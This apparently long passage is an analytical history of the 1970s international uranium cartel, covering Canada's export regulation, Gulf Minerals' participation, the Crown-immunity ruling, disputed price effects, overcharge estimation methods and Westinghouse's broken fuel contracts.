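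Austin said the government could remove that risk with a regulation, but would act only if the producers requested it, because its policy was not to force anyone into an arrangement. The producers had to decide that night, because the Canadians would have to state their position in the morning. Denison, Rio Algom and Eldorado agreed to make the request. Austin said he would not ask Gulf or Uranerz to agree.

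The minutes are good evidence that the request was made, but the claim that Austin already had his orders rests on Gray's account. If Gray is right, the producers based their decision on misleading advice. A senior official told them that the period to 1977 was a reasonable risk when the cabinet had concluded that it was not. Austin's statement about not forcing anyone is also hard to reconcile with what he told Gulf and Uranerz on 10 April, which was that the government would direct them to take part if the other producers agreed to be directed.

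The Canadian government owned Eldorado, one of the three producers requesting regulation, so the company was asking its own shareholder for it. Austin was president of Uranium Canada, the state company that held the government's uranium stockpile.

### How the regulation worked

On 14 June Austin sent Macdonald a memorandum for the cabinet. It recommended that ministers approve the Johannesburg terms and issue a regulation to make Canadian producers comply with them. Austin wrote that this would exempt the arrangement from the Combines Investigation Act and protect the producers from litigation under "anti-cartel legislation". He added that all the producers supported the proposal, but Gulf and Uranerz did not.

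The cabinet then issued the regulation, which authorised the Atomic Energy Control Board, the federal nuclear regulator, to set prices for uranium exports and divide the sales among Canadian producers. The Board had to follow directions from the energy minister. Macdonald's first direction, on 23 August 1972, covered all exports except those to the United States.

The Club's terms thus became conditions for a Canadian export permit. If Denison had offered uranium to a Swiss utility at 50 cents below the Club's minimum, the Board could have refused the permit, and Denison would have had no lawful way to deliver.

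The direction had two limits that became important later. It applied only to exports, so it did not tell producers what to charge Canadian utilities. It also could not have compelled what producers did before August 1972, and by then they had already attended several meetings and agreed on prices and market shares.

### Gulf Minerals: coerced or willing?

Gulf Minerals Canada was a subsidiary of Gulf Oil in Pittsburgh, which had to worry about American antitrust law. Gulf Minerals also needed a cartel less than the other Canadian producers did, because it had already found a buyer for much of its uranium. Gulf later maintained that it had joined under an implied threat of being driven out of Canada.

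Gulf's files from the spring of 1972 give that claim some support. Macdonald met three Gulf representatives on 23 March and said he "urgently hoped" the company would participate. A Gulf memo records that he strongly implied the government would enforce any agreement the producers reached, perhaps through a marketing board. At the meeting of 10 April, Gulf and Uranerz said they would take part only if doing so did not violate American or German antitrust law. Austin replied that both were Canadian corporations and had to obey Canadian law. Roger Allen, a lawyer for Gulf, noted afterwards that neither company had been given a chance to agree or object.

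On 28 April an internal memo in Pittsburgh concluded that resisting the government's "coercive pressure" would almost certainly have severe consequences for Gulf. The company was in a weak position because Rabbit Lake was not due to start production until 1975, and Gulf would then need the government's permission to export.

Government records make Gulf look more willing. The two sides recorded one exchange at a producers' meeting on 9 May differently. Runnalls wrote in his minutes that Austin asked whether Gulf was prepared to go ahead and take the associated risk, and that Nick Ediger, Gulf's manager, said yes. Ediger wrote in his own note that all the Canadian producers confirmed they would go to Johannesburg, but added, "No one asked me so I kept my mouth shut."

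Runnalls and Ediger both had reasons to slant their accounts. The government needed every Canadian producer to take part, and Gulf needed evidence of its reluctance in case it ever had to defend itself in an American court. Ediger also wrote in his note that Gulf was still seeking a legal opinion on its position in the United States, which makes an unqualified yes less likely. But if he did stay silent while the others confirmed, Runnalls could reasonably have taken his silence as agreement.

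Later evidence fits less well with the claim that Gulf was simply coerced. *Time*, in *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout*, reported that one of Gulf's lawyers wrote a memo in June 1972 on the possible advantages of membership, and suggested that Gulf could blame everything on the Canadian government if the cartel came to light. Another Gulf officer combined the Club's scattered rules into a single code on his own initiative. The Club also ordered Gulf's subsidiary to buy 300 tons from an Australian company as a penalty for trying to take over a Japanese sale, so Gulf was competing for business within the Club, not just attending its meetings.

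Gulf also had a commercial reason to attend the meetings. Denison's president wanted the Rabbit Lake mine postponed or scaled back, and Rio Algom refused to discuss anything unless the mine's owners gave up part of their share. If Gulf had stayed away, those rivals would have decided how much of the market the new mine would get. One participant told Gray that nobody really wanted to attend, but they couldn't risk being absent while the others divided the market.

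The documents suggest that Gulf was both pressured and willing. Canada pressed it hard between March and May, and there is no sign that Gulf sought out a cartel. But by June, at least one of its lawyers saw benefits in membership and regarded the government's pressure as a useful excuse. The order that could have given Gulf a full defence came only on 23 August. Gulf could cite threats but no legal command for what it did before then, including the trip to Johannesburg.

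### Canada charges its own producers

Macdonald, by then the finance minister, was still defending the cartel on 16 June 1977, when he said on television that Canada had acted to protect itself from "predatory American tactics". On 30 September Warren Allmand, the minister of consumer and corporate affairs, ordered an inquiry into the uranium industry under the Combines Investigation Act. Denison published a reply within three weeks, titled *The "Uranium Cartel" Myth*.

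The inquiry and the decision to prosecute took almost four years. By 1981 opposition members of Parliament were demanding a full account of what the government and producers had done. In a review of Gray's book *The Great Uranium Cartel*, Perks describes a government caught between covering up its own role and prosecuting its partners.

The Canadian government chose to prosecute, and on 8 July 1981 prosecutors charged six companies in a Toronto court, as the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Uranium Firms Charged* reported. Denison, Gulf Minerals, Rio Algom and Uranerz were private, while the government owned Eldorado and Uranium Canada. Prosecutors also named 21 co-conspirators.

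The charge alleged a conspiracy between September 1970 and April 1978 to lessen competition unduly in the production, sale or supply of uranium in Canada. Much of this lay outside Macdonald's direction, which he issued almost two years after the alleged conspiracy began and which governed exports, not competition within Canada. A company that had relied on the regulation to protect all its dealings with the other producers would have been at serious legal risk.

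### The Crown corporations' immunity

Eldorado and Uranium Canada asked the Ontario courts to stop the case against them. They argued that they were agents of the Crown (the state) and that the Combines Investigation Act did not apply to the Crown. The trial-level court and the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the Attorney General's appeal on 15 December 1983 in *R. v. Eldorado Nuclear Ltd.; R. v. Uranium Canada Ltd*.

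Justice Brian Dickson wrote for five of the seven judges. *Newspaper Chains Acquitted*, a round-up of court decisions in the Canadian Competition Policy Record, quotes his reasoning at length. He started from the Interpretation Act, under which a statute binds the Crown only if it includes a provision to that effect, and the Combines Investigation Act had no such provision. An agent of the Crown who commits a common-law wrong such as negligence is still personally liable, because the conduct is unlawful regardless of statute. But price-fixing was a crime only because Parliament had made it one, so if the Act did not bind an agent acting for the Crown, the agent had not broken it.

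Dickson then limited this immunity. Parliament had made each company a Crown agent "for all its purposes", but he held that a company was immune only when it acted to further the Crown's purposes. He gave the example of a militiaman who drove a military vehicle carelessly while on duty. The driver could not claim immunity, because his careless driving did not advance the militia's purposes.

Uranium Canada was almost a government department. Its board consisted entirely of senior public servants, it had no employees or offices of its own, and its total assets were $9. It could exercise its powers only with the cabinet's approval, and Dickson held that it was immune if the cabinet had approved the conduct in question. Eldorado, on paper, could operate without instructions from the government. But Parliament had described both companies as Crown agents in identical words, and Dickson held that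 the courts could not give those words two meanings.

The Attorney General argued that a trial should decide whether the companies had gone beyond their authority. Dickson answered that the Attorney General had offered no evidence of this in any of the three courts, and had not even claimed that Uranium Canada acted without the cabinet's approval. That claim would have been hard to support, because Austin's memorandum of June 1972 had asked the cabinet to approve the cartel's terms, and the regulation followed.

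Justice Bertha Wilson and one other judge would have let the case against Eldorado continue. In Wilson's view, the government had to have authorised a Crown agent's means as well as its purpose, unless it controlled the agent so closely that agent and government were practically the same. She accepted that this might be true of Uranium Canada, but thought Eldorado had a good deal of freedom and could have purposes of its own. She also thought courts should presume that an agent had no authority to break the law unless the agent showed that it could not do its job otherwise.

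Wilson doubted that Parliament had ever expected its companies to join an illegal conspiracy and rely on immunity while "leaving their co-conspirators to the full rigours of the law". Her objection exposes a weakness in the majority's rule, which lets the state draw private companies into fixing prices with an immune state company and leaves them with all the criminal risk.

### What companies could rely on

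On 20 December 1983, five days after the judgment, Justice Minister Mark MacGuigan said it would be unfair to prosecute the four private producers when the Crown companies were immune. The government stayed the charges against all four, which stopped the case without acquitting them. So no trial decided whether the cartel had broken Canadian law, or whether the 1972 regulation would have been a defence.

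The private companies might have had a strong argument on exports. In a separate case about bus fares, the defendants cited earlier Canadian decisions to argue that courts should presume an official power to fix rates is exercised in the public interest. Justice Dupont found the bus case significantly different from those decisions because the ministry approving the fares did not know that the companies had rigged their bids. The uranium producers could have argued that their government knew everything, since its officials had attended the meetings and its minister had set the terms. That argument would have been weaker for sales within Canada, which the direction did not cover.

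In September 1972 Melouney reported that each Australian company planned to seek protection by registering its agreement with the official registrar under the country's trade practices law. The companies also knew that proposed uranium legislation might make registration unnecessary. After the December election brought a change of government, Melouney warned Mazel that the exemption in the earlier bill might not survive.

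The one dependable benefit of official backing for Canadian producers was that the permit system bound them all while the regulation was in force, so none had to trust the others to keep to the agreed prices. Official backing gave them much less certainty about later legal liability. The government that had organised the cartel could change its mind, and a regulation protected at most the conduct it required. A company that took part because of a minister's wishes, or an official's view that the risk was reasonable, had no assurance that a court would accept either as a defence.

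Canada could promise even less about foreign courts. The government sent diplomatic notes to explain its role to American judges, and later filed briefs in the lawsuits. In one brief, printed in the Canadian Competition Policy Record in 1981, it complained that the courts had not given its statements appropriate weight. By then the Canadian producers had settled the American lawsuits, months before their own government charged them.

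In April 1984 the Canadian government introduced a bill to overhaul the Combines Investigation Act. One of its aims was to broaden the exemption for export agreements, according to the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Competition Law Reform Bill Introduced*. A wider exemption would give exporters a statutory rule to consult before making an agreement, which the uranium producers lacked in 1972.

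## Whether the cartel raised uranium prices

Official backing helped hold the Canadian producers to the Club's rules, but it could not by itself make uranium expensive. Between January 1973 and September 1976, the American price for immediate delivery rose from $5.95 to $41 per pound. The Club was active for most of that time, but an oil crisis, new enrichment contracts and the collapse of Westinghouse's supply promises would have raised the price even without it. The Club's price lists probably raised what buyers paid outside the United States modestly in 1972 and 1973, but its part in the much larger rise that followed remains in dispute.

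### Prices from 1969 to 1976

Uranium had no single price. The Club set minimum prices, utilities outside the United States negotiated with its members, and American utilities bought in a market that the embargo largely closed to foreign uranium. The American price is the best documented because the broker Nuexco published a monthly "Exchange Value", its judgement of the current price based on confidential reports from subscribers. The figures below come from the 1976 hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, which includes Nuexco's price history and the Canadian government's statement. They are in dollars per pound, not adjusted for inflation.

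| Date | Minimum enforced by Canada | Prices outside the US | US price, immediate delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1969 | None | – | $6.35 |
| 1972 | $5.40 | About $5.50 | $5.95 |
| July 1973 | – | – | $6.50 |
| December 1973 | – | – | $7.00 |
| January 1974 | $8.20 (during 1974) | $12.50 (Canadian offers, early 1974) | $7.70 |
| December 1974 | – | – | $15.00 |
| August 1975 | None | – | $26.00 |
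| December 1975 | None | – | $35.00 |
| September 1976 | None | About $30 (sellers' claim, autumn 1976) | $41.00 |

The Canadian offers of $12.50 were probably for delivery some years ahead, so they are hard to compare with the American price beside them. In November 1973 Nuexco valued uranium for immediate delivery at $6.75 and uranium for delivery in 1980 at $11.50. Comparing a cartel quotation for delivery in 1980 with the immediate price therefore makes the cartel's uranium look much more expensive than it was.

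Inflation explains only a small part of the rise. In 2004 dollars, NEI Magazine puts the price at $20.90 in January 1973 and nearly $110 in September 1976, more than a fivefold increase. But most utilities did not pay $41. *Market Coordination by the Uranium Oxide Industry* (Rothwell, 1980) points out that the average price was much lower because many deliveries still took place under older fixed-price contracts.

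The cartel's minimum prices probably had only a small effect on what buyers paid in 1972, and only for later deliveries. Some sellers would have charged less without the minimums, since RTZ had to get the Club's permission to match Nufcor's low price for the Japanese utility Chubu. But for immediate delivery, Canada's minimum of $5.40 was slightly below what uranium was already selling for outside the United States.

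By December 1974 the American price was nearly double Canada's minimum, and early in 1975 Canada withdrew its minimums because market prices had risen above them. The price lists alone therefore cannot explain a price of $41. If the Club contributed to that price, its members must have done something more, such as holding back uranium or changing how contracts set prices.

### Other causes of the rise

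Nuexco traced the start of the price rise to the AEC's decision in late 1972 to replace requirements contracts for enrichment with fixed-commitment contracts. The new contracts ran for up to 18 years, and utilities that signed them had to supply the uranium to be enriched, so they rushed to find it. At one point in the late summer of 1973, at least 15 requests for offers were open, and only two or three American producers regularly answered such requests.

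Meanwhile, supply was shrinking. Australia's new government had halted export contracts. South African mines produced uranium as a by-product of gold, and higher gold prices led them to work poorer ore and produce less of both. An American producer, the Susquehanna Corporation, decided to leave the business and secretly bought the 4 or 5 million pounds of uranium it still owed its customers. Nuexco said these purchases caused much of the early price rise from $5.95 to $6.50.

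The Arab oil embargo of late 1973 then made nuclear power more attractive. France, which had been selling uranium cheaply, decided to keep it for its own expanding reactor programme. According to the Canadian government, the first sign of a turnaround came in October 1973, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American utility, asked for some 86 million pounds of uranium. Two American producers reportedly wanted $12 to $16 per pound, plus adjustments for inflation, which was well above any price the Club had set at the time.

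Westinghouse had promised its customers about 65 million pounds of uranium that it did not have. George White, Nuexco's president, explained that such short sales satisfy buyers without taking any uranium off the market. In his view they held prices down around 1970, discouraged mines from expanding and made the later rise steeper. In September 1975 Westinghouse announced that it could not deliver, and all its customers had to look for uranium at once. The price climbed from $26 in August to $35 in December.

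Albert Bethel, who ran Westinghouse's uranium business, disputed part of this. He told the subcommittee that every reactor order was public, so producers could work out how much uranium each reactor would need, regardless of who had promised to supply it. They also knew that Westinghouse had no mines. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Westinghouse misled producers about demand, but not to the point about late 1975, when utilities that had thought their supplies were secure suddenly had to compete for uranium.

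The timing of price changes in 1975 also favours an American explanation. In June the US government let utilities postpone enrichment, which cut their unfilled uranium needs for 1978 to 1985 by an average of 17%. Prices for delivery in 1977 to 1979 levelled off in June and July. The price for 1980 delivery had already stopped rising in May and stayed at $35.55 through August. Westinghouse's announcement in September set off a new round of buying. The Club had apparently disbanded by then, although the Canadian government said that meetings continued intermittently until October.

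Buyers were paying for protection against a shortage they expected, and actual shortage had little to do with the price rise. Mines were producing more than reactors used, and NEI Magazine estimates that American companies held over two years' supply at the end of 1974. Because buyers were nervous, even a modest restriction by the Club could have raised prices a lot, but so could any other bad news about supply.

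### How the Club could have raised prices

White recalled that in 1972 utilities began reporting new foreign quotations that "looked surprisingly alike". A buyer who receives several similar offers has little reason to think a better one exists. The Club's bidding rules could therefore have raised the price utilities expected to pay, as well as the price of the contract being bid on.

Bethel thought the Club's pricing clauses did more damage than its minimums. Under these clauses, the contract set only a floor, and the buyer paid the world market price at delivery. Bethel suggested that the members might have planned to sell about 5% of their uranium at stated prices and use those sales to set the price of the other 95%. If they sold 5 tons out of 100 at $20 instead of $15, the extra $5 would apply to all 100 tons.

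The Club's rules did allow such clauses for deliveries after 1978. Late in 1974, two American utilities also accepted market-price terms for large purchases of foreign uranium. But Bethel produced no public document to support the 5% figure.

Withholding uranium would have had a stronger effect on prices. Marian Radetzki, an economist who published a study of the uranium market in 1981, considers the cartel important for this reason. On his account, new enrichment rules led utilities to rush to buy uranium, and producers who had already learned to cooperate responded by temporarily leaving the market. They returned once the price had reached about $40.

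Westinghouse's experience fits this account. It sought offers in late 1973 and again in June and July 1974, but received no firm quotations. In early 1976 it approached more than 40 suppliers, with the same result. At Las Palmas, the members agreed to consult the Club before dealing with Westinghouse, which could explain some of these refusals.

But Bethel acknowledged that utilities had met with the same silence, and some American producers had also withdrawn in 1973 to reassess their mines. A seller who expects a higher price next year has good reason to wait, with or without an agreement. Radetzki also notes that output outside the communist countries rose by 15% between 1973 and 1976, so any producers who withheld uranium did so by refusing new contracts, not by cutting production. There is good evidence that many producers stopped selling, but much weaker evidence that the Club's members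 did so by agreement, because the Australians were under a government ban and the French were worried about their own supply.

### Nuexco's changing account

White told the subcommittee that the Club was not a significant factor in the American price rise, because the Club's prices consistently lagged behind American ones. Nuexco reached the same conclusion in its October 1976 report and left the Club off its list of 11 main causes.

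Nuexco's own monthly reports from 1974 are harder to reconcile with this. In February the company calculated that the Club's proposed prices for delivery in 1980 were 10% to 20% above Nuexco's Exchange Value. In April it reported that uranium prices were "materially lower in the U.S. than in the world market". It said foreign companies were therefore buying aggressively in the United States, and that their purchases had contributed materially to the rise in prices for early delivery. The October 1976 report instead said that foreign buyers had come because American supplies were more secure, not because foreign prices were higher.

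White argued that the Club's prices were above the market when the members chose them but below it by the time they took effect. Members needed a month or more to consult at home, then several more months to negotiate with buyers. The rise in market prices supports his explanation. Nuexco's value for 1980 delivery rose from $11.50 in November 1973 to $35.55 in May 1975, or about 6.5% a month. At that rate, the market would overtake a price set 10% to 20% above it in roughly six weeks to three months.

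The Club's prices could still have affected the market even if market prices later rose above them. An American producer who learned that foreign sellers wanted 15% more would have had less reason to accept the current price. Time reported that many American producers tied their prices to world prices. White's argument is strong evidence that the Club did not hold American prices at a level it chose, but weaker evidence that it had no influence on them.

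Foreign buyers' purchases were fairly small. By the start of 1976, American producers had committed to deliver about 4,000 tons abroad between 1975 and 1979, a little under a third of one year's output from American mines around 1970. Purchases on that scale could move the price of the limited supply available for early delivery, but they are unlikely to explain most of a sevenfold rise.

Nuexco had its own interests at stake as a witness. It earned commissions from trades, served producers as well as utilities, and had bought the uranium for Susquehanna under its own name to conceal the buyer. Its business also relied on people believing that its Exchange Value reflected a real market. But it usually charged a fixed number of cents per pound, so higher prices did not automatically increase its commissions. The monthly reports are better evidence than the testimony of what was happening in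 1974, because Nuexco wrote them before the lawsuits, in which billions of dollars depended on the cartel's effect.

### When a cartel gains from a higher price

A cartel earns more revenue from a higher price only if its sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Economists measure this response by an elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity for each 1% change in price. The cartel sells whatever buyers still want after other producers have sold their output, so the elasticity of demand for its product is

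E = [Ed − (1 − M)Es] / M

where Ed is the elasticity of total demand, Es is the elasticity of supply from producers outside the cartel, and M is the cartel's share of the market. Revenue rises with the price if E lies between 0 and −1.

Suppose that the elasticity of demand for uranium (Ed) is −0.2, the elasticity of outsiders' supply (Es) is 0.5, and a cartel raises the price by 10% in a market of 100 tons. Buyers cut their purchases to 98 tons. If the cartel began with 80 tons, outsiders expand from 20 tons to 21, and the cartel's sales fall to 77. The elasticity of demand for the cartel's uranium (E) is then −0.375, and its revenue rises by about 6%. If the cartel began with only 40 tons, outsiders expand from 60 to 63, and the cartel's sales fall to 35. E is then −1.25, and its revenue falls by about 4%. With these elasticities, the cartel needs about 47% of the market to break even on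 revenue. It could increase its profit with a slightly smaller share, because producing less would also reduce its costs.

The Club's share of the uranium market depends on whether the American market is included. Leonard Ross, a member of the California Public Utilities Commission, told the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations that producers in the four countries, together with RTZ, supplied 97% of the 1975 needs of consumers outside the United States and the Soviet bloc. A production forecast in the same hearing record includes American mines, and there all other non-communist producers account for only 44% of expected output in 1972. The embargo kept the Club's uranium out of American reactors but did not stop American mines from selling abroad. A high price outside the United States would therefore attract competitors outside the Club's control.

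These competitors needed time to expand. If the elasticity of demand for uranium (Ed) is −0.05 and the elasticity of competitors' supply (Es) is only 0.1, a cartel with a 44% share faces a demand elasticity (E) of −0.24 and gains from raising its price. If Es later rises to 1 as new mines open, E becomes −1.39 and raising the price reduces the cartel's revenue. So without help from American producers, the Club could have profited from higher prices for a few years, but not indefinitely.

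American producers did respond to the higher price. *An Analysis of Competitive Structure in the Uranium Supply Industry* (Mulholland, Haring and Martin, 1979), a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that many new companies entered the American industry after the price rise of 1973 and 1974. It concluded that the industry was workably competitive, because no small group of companies dominated it and newcomers faced no serious barriers. The report based this conclusion on the industry's structure and did not test whether anyone had fixed prices. Its findings make a lasting conspiracy among American producers less likely, but they could still have colluded for a few years before the new mines opened.

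### The alleged bargain with American producers

The Club would have been much stronger with the cooperation of American producers. Westinghouse alleged that it gained this cooperation in March 1973, when American producers agreed not to oppose the end of the embargo and foreign producers promised in return not to undercut them in the American market. Such a deal would have protected American mines from cheap imports while giving foreign mines access to the largest group of customers.

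Westinghouse connected the deal with a uranium seminar in Oak Brook, Illinois, organised by the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. About 190 people attended, including utility representatives and AEC officials. The subcommittee's counsel, John Atkisson, doubted that anyone could run a cartel from such a gathering. Bethel replied that a small group of producers had discussed the deal separately, at about the same time.

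Bethel said the evidence was in confidential court documents and he was not familiar with the details. James Harding, the California energy official who had released the Mary Kathleen papers in the United States, confirmed that those papers contained nothing to support the allegation. White said he knew of no such deal. He recalled that some American producers had changed their minds about the embargo in 1974, after prices began to rise quickly, but said they had not all done so together.

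The public evidence from 1976 therefore shows a motive and an opportunity but not an agreement. Even if the producers made the bargain, it could hardly explain the price of uranium for immediate delivery in 1973 or 1974, because foreign uranium could not enter American reactors until 1977. It would have mattered more for long-term contracts. By Bethel's figures, foreign sellers accounted for 90% of the increase in American utilities' forward commitments in 1974, and a promise not to undercut American producers could have raised the prices in those contracts.

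### Statistical estimates

To measure a cartel's effect, economists estimate the "but-for" price, which is what buyers would have paid without the cartel. The usual method compares prices during the cartel with prices before and after it, while allowing for changes in costs and demand. Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel (2016), in *Cartel Dating*, use a standard version:

price = a + b × D + c × (costs and demand) + g × (previous price) + error

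D is a dummy variable that equals 1 while the cartel is active and 0 otherwise. The number b is the cartel's immediate effect on the price. Because each month's price partly depends on the last, the effect builds towards b / (1 − g). If b is $1 and g is 0.9, the cartel adds $1 in the first month, about $7.20 by the twelfth and eventually $10.

The method works badly if the switch has the wrong dates. Suppose the price is $6 for 20 quarters, except for ten in the middle when a cartel raises it to $16. With the right dates, the estimated overcharge is $10. If the economist dates the cartel five quarters too early, the supposed cartel period contains five quarters at $6 and five at $16, and so does the supposed competitive period. Both average $11, so the estimated overcharge is zero. Boswijk and colleagues prove that wrong dates generally bias the estimated overcharge downwards. When they applied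 their method to a European sodium chlorate cartel, they found that using the official dates would miss more than a quarter of the damage.

*Calculating the damage of a cartel subject to transition periods* (Lunde, Sandberg and Söderberg, 2019) compares the usual dummy-variable model of the uranium cartel's effect with a smooth transition model, which lets the effect grow and fade gradually. The estimated damage is about 18 times as large with the smooth transition model.

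A typical smooth transition replaces the switch with an S-shaped curve:

G(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here t is time, m is the midpoint of the transition and s is its speed. G rises from near 0 to near 1. With a speed of 0.25 per month, G is 0.18 six months before the midpoint, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.82 six months after it. A second curve, which may have a different speed, brings the effect back down. The economist estimates the timing from the prices, without having to rely on the dates of the members' meetings.

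For uranium, a switch that is on from 1972 to 1975 counts almost two years of prices near $6 as cartel prices and the $41 price of September 1976 as competitive. Both shrink the estimated overcharge. A gradual curve can assign a small effect to 1972 and a large one to 1976, when deliveries and new contracts might still have reflected the Club's earlier decisions.

The same flexibility creates a risk, because a curve that rises from 1973 and peaks in 1976 also matches the rush into enrichment contracts, the oil crisis and the scramble by Westinghouse's customers. A model can separate the Club's effect from the effects of these events only if it measures them well, which is difficult because each happened once and they overlapped. The significance of the ratio of 18 also depends on the size of the smaller estimate. If a dummy-variable model found an overcharge of 10 cents per pound, 18 times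 that would be $1.80, a small part of the $35 rise.

Overcharges by other cartels give a rough idea of how much the Club could have raised prices. *Price-Fixing Overcharges* (Connor 2018), a survey of 674 estimates, found a median overcharge of 32% for international cartels. If the Club had raised the American price of September 1976 by 32%, the competitive price would have been about $31, close to the $30 or so that White thought normal based on a rough analysis of rising costs. The Club would then account for about $10 of the $35 rise, which would be a very large sum across millions of pounds of uranium but less than a third of the increase.

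## The broken Westinghouse contracts and the exposure of the cartel

A utility could absorb a higher uranium price because fuel was a small part of the cost of nuclear power, but Westinghouse could not, having promised to deliver tens of millions of pounds at about $10 a pound and bought only a fraction of that amount. When it tried to escape those contracts, proof that the Club existed became potentially worth billions of dollars.

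### Why Westinghouse promised cheap fuel

Westinghouse offered the fuel to help sell its reactors. Robert Merhige, the federal judge in Richmond, Virginia, who heard most of the later lawsuits, gave a good account of the company's reasoning in *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Westinghouse Elec. Corp* (1981), a dispute over used fuel. He examined how the company had won an order for two Florida reactors in 1965 and 1966.

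At the time, coal, oil and gas were cheap, few utilities were ordering reactors, and no nuclear plant was running in the American South. Florida Power & Light had no nuclear expertise and wanted the manufacturer to take responsibility for the fuel. Its chief executive said he did not want to buy a sheep and then arrange for the shearing, dyeing and weaving. "I want to buy a suit already made," he said. General Electric was competing for the order, and Westinghouse concluded that it had to guarantee the cost of fuel for ten years to win the contract.

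Westinghouse charged for the fuel by the amount of electricity the reactors generated, whatever it had to pay for uranium. One witness said its cost assumptions rested on "very little knowledge". Merhige found that the company did not examine the fuel cycle in detail until after it had signed. Westinghouse also expected to gain $16 million to $19 million by reprocessing the used fuel, which means recovering the leftover uranium and plutonium. The recovered material could have replaced mined uranium in later fuel loads, but nobody had yet reprocessed reactor fuel commercially.

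The Florida contract was an early one. A case note in the Monash University Law Review, *Rio Tinto-Zinc Corporation v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1978), dates Westinghouse's uranium contracts with American utilities to between 1966 and 1974. The contract prices rose with the cost of living but not with the price of uranium.

During a glut, buying the uranium early seemed to make little sense, because a company would have paid for storage and interest on material it expected to find at a similar price later. Westinghouse's Albert Bethel told the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations that Nuexco and the utilities' consultants had been predicting stable prices. Utilities therefore ordered fuel for only a reactor's first few years. Westinghouse probably put off buying the uranium it had promised for the same reason.

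Gulf's chairman, Jerry McAfee, told Time that Westinghouse deserved the same rights as any commodity speculator who had badly misjudged the market. The comparison is a little unfair, because Westinghouse was trying to sell reactors, not to profit from a fall in uranium prices. But it had taken the same risk as a speculator, and for several years it could have reduced that risk cheaply.

According to an article in the hearing record by Douglas Johnson, the president of the uranium producer United Nuclear, uranium cost about $6 per pound in April 1973 for immediate delivery and up to about $9 for delivery in 1980. At those prices, Westinghouse could have covered many of its promises without a loss, although an order for the whole amount would have driven the price up. The unsuccessful requests for offers that Bethel described began only in late 1973. After that, Westinghouse made only one major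 purchase, of 2 million pounds from a utility that had more than it needed.

### The size of the shortfall

Estimates of the uranium at stake range from 60 million to about 80 million pounds, mainly because some count everything Westinghouse had promised and others count only what it lacked. Maher (1978), in *Time, Uranium and the Legislative Process*, put the promises at about 80 million pounds and the company's own supply at no more than 15 million, leaving a shortfall of 65 million. The Monash case note gives 79 million pounds for the contracts. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* (1976), by a Wyoming lawyer, gives a shortfall of at least 65 million pounds, and McAfee's figure was 60 million.

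The table shows the extra cost of buying uranium to fill contracts that paid $10 per pound, with 72 million pounds as a middle figure. The lower price is close to the market price just before Westinghouse announced it would not deliver, and the higher price is the market price a year later.

| Uranium to buy | Extra cost at $25 per pound | Extra cost at $41 per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million pounds | $0.98 billion | $2.02 billion |
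| 72 million pounds | $1.08 billion | $2.23 billion |
| 80 million pounds | $1.20 billion | $2.48 billion |

Westinghouse already held some uranium, so the first row is the best guide to what it still had to spend. All the figures are rough because deliveries would have continued until 1994, when both the market price and the inflation-adjusted contract price might have been very different. Still, they are similar to estimates from the time. Bethel recalled that early press reports put the possible cost at somewhat over $1 billion, and that lawyers later mentioned $2.5 billion at the opening of a trial in Pittsburgh.

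The announcement sent Westinghouse's customers into the market, which probably made the company's position worse. By September 1976 the price had risen by another $15. Each extra dollar added $65 million to the cost of covering the shortfall, so the rise added almost $1 billion.

### The announcement and the lawsuits

After failing to renegotiate its contracts, Westinghouse announced on 8 September 1975 that it would not honour them. It told 27 utilities that delivery had become commercially impracticable because oil prices had risen in 1973 and foreign governments and companies had restricted uranium supplies. It was already accusing foreign producers about a year before it obtained the Club's papers.

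The utilities had to replace the fuel while they argued over who should pay for it. The Wyoming lawyer had worked on contracts in which utilities paid almost $40 per pound for uranium they thought they had secured from Westinghouse at $8.

Sixteen utilities sued Westinghouse for about $2 billion in total, according to the Monash case note, though newspapers later counted 17 lawsuits. Merhige took charge of 13 federal cases in Richmond. Duquesne Light and other utilities sued in a Pennsylvania state court in Pittsburgh, and there was another case in Sweden. The Tennessee Valley Authority asked for an injunction as well as damages (Merhige, *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Westinghouse Electric Corp*, 1977). In February 1976 Merhige ordered an allocation of the uranium that Westinghouse did have (Richmond Times-Dispatch, *Uranium Trial Start Delayed*, 1979).

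### Commercial impracticability

Westinghouse relied on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every American state has adopted for sales of goods. The section excuses a seller who fails to deliver if some event has made delivery impracticable and the parties had assumed when they signed that no such event would occur. It does not excuse a seller who accepted the risk of that event. A seller who can still deliver part of the goods must divide them fairly among its customers.

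Under the code's official commentary, a higher cost does not by itself excuse a seller, because buyers agree to fixed prices to protect themselves from market changes. If uranium had fallen to $4, the utilities would still have owed Westinghouse $10. A severe shortage can excuse a seller if it results from an event such as a war, an embargo or an unforeseen shutdown of major sources of supply. In its announcement, Westinghouse blamed the oil crisis and restricted supplies as well as the price, which fitted this wording well.

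American courts rarely accepted the excuse. In 1966 a federal appeals court refused extra payment to a shipowner who had to sail around Africa after the Suez Canal closed, though the detour's extra cost was about 14% of the contract price. Westinghouse faced a proportionally much larger loss, because it would have had to buy uranium at $41 and sell it at about $10. However, the size of the loss does not show which side had agreed to bear the risk.

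A hidden cartel could have given Westinghouse two arguments. The company could say that it had accepted the ordinary risks of supply and demand, but not the risk that sellers would secretly agree on prices with government help. And if the Club's members had agreed not to sell to Westinghouse, it could claim that it faced an artificial shortage as well as a high price.

Both arguments faced serious objections. Westinghouse had to show that the Club had caused enough of the price rise to make delivery impracticable, but the oil crisis, the new enrichment contracts and Westinghouse's own promises to deliver uranium it had not secured could explain much of the rise. It also had to explain why it had not bought uranium at $6. And it could hardly claim that a cartel was unforeseeable when it signed its last contracts, because the trade press had been writing about the Club since 1972. Bethel confirmed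 that Westinghouse had subscribed to Nuexco's reports for many years.

Excusing Westinghouse would also leave the utilities and their customers to pay for the cartel's conduct. The utilities had not joined the Club, and they had signed fixed-price contracts to avoid this very risk. If the court enforced the contracts, Westinghouse could still try to recover its losses from the producers.

### Merhige's decision and the settlements

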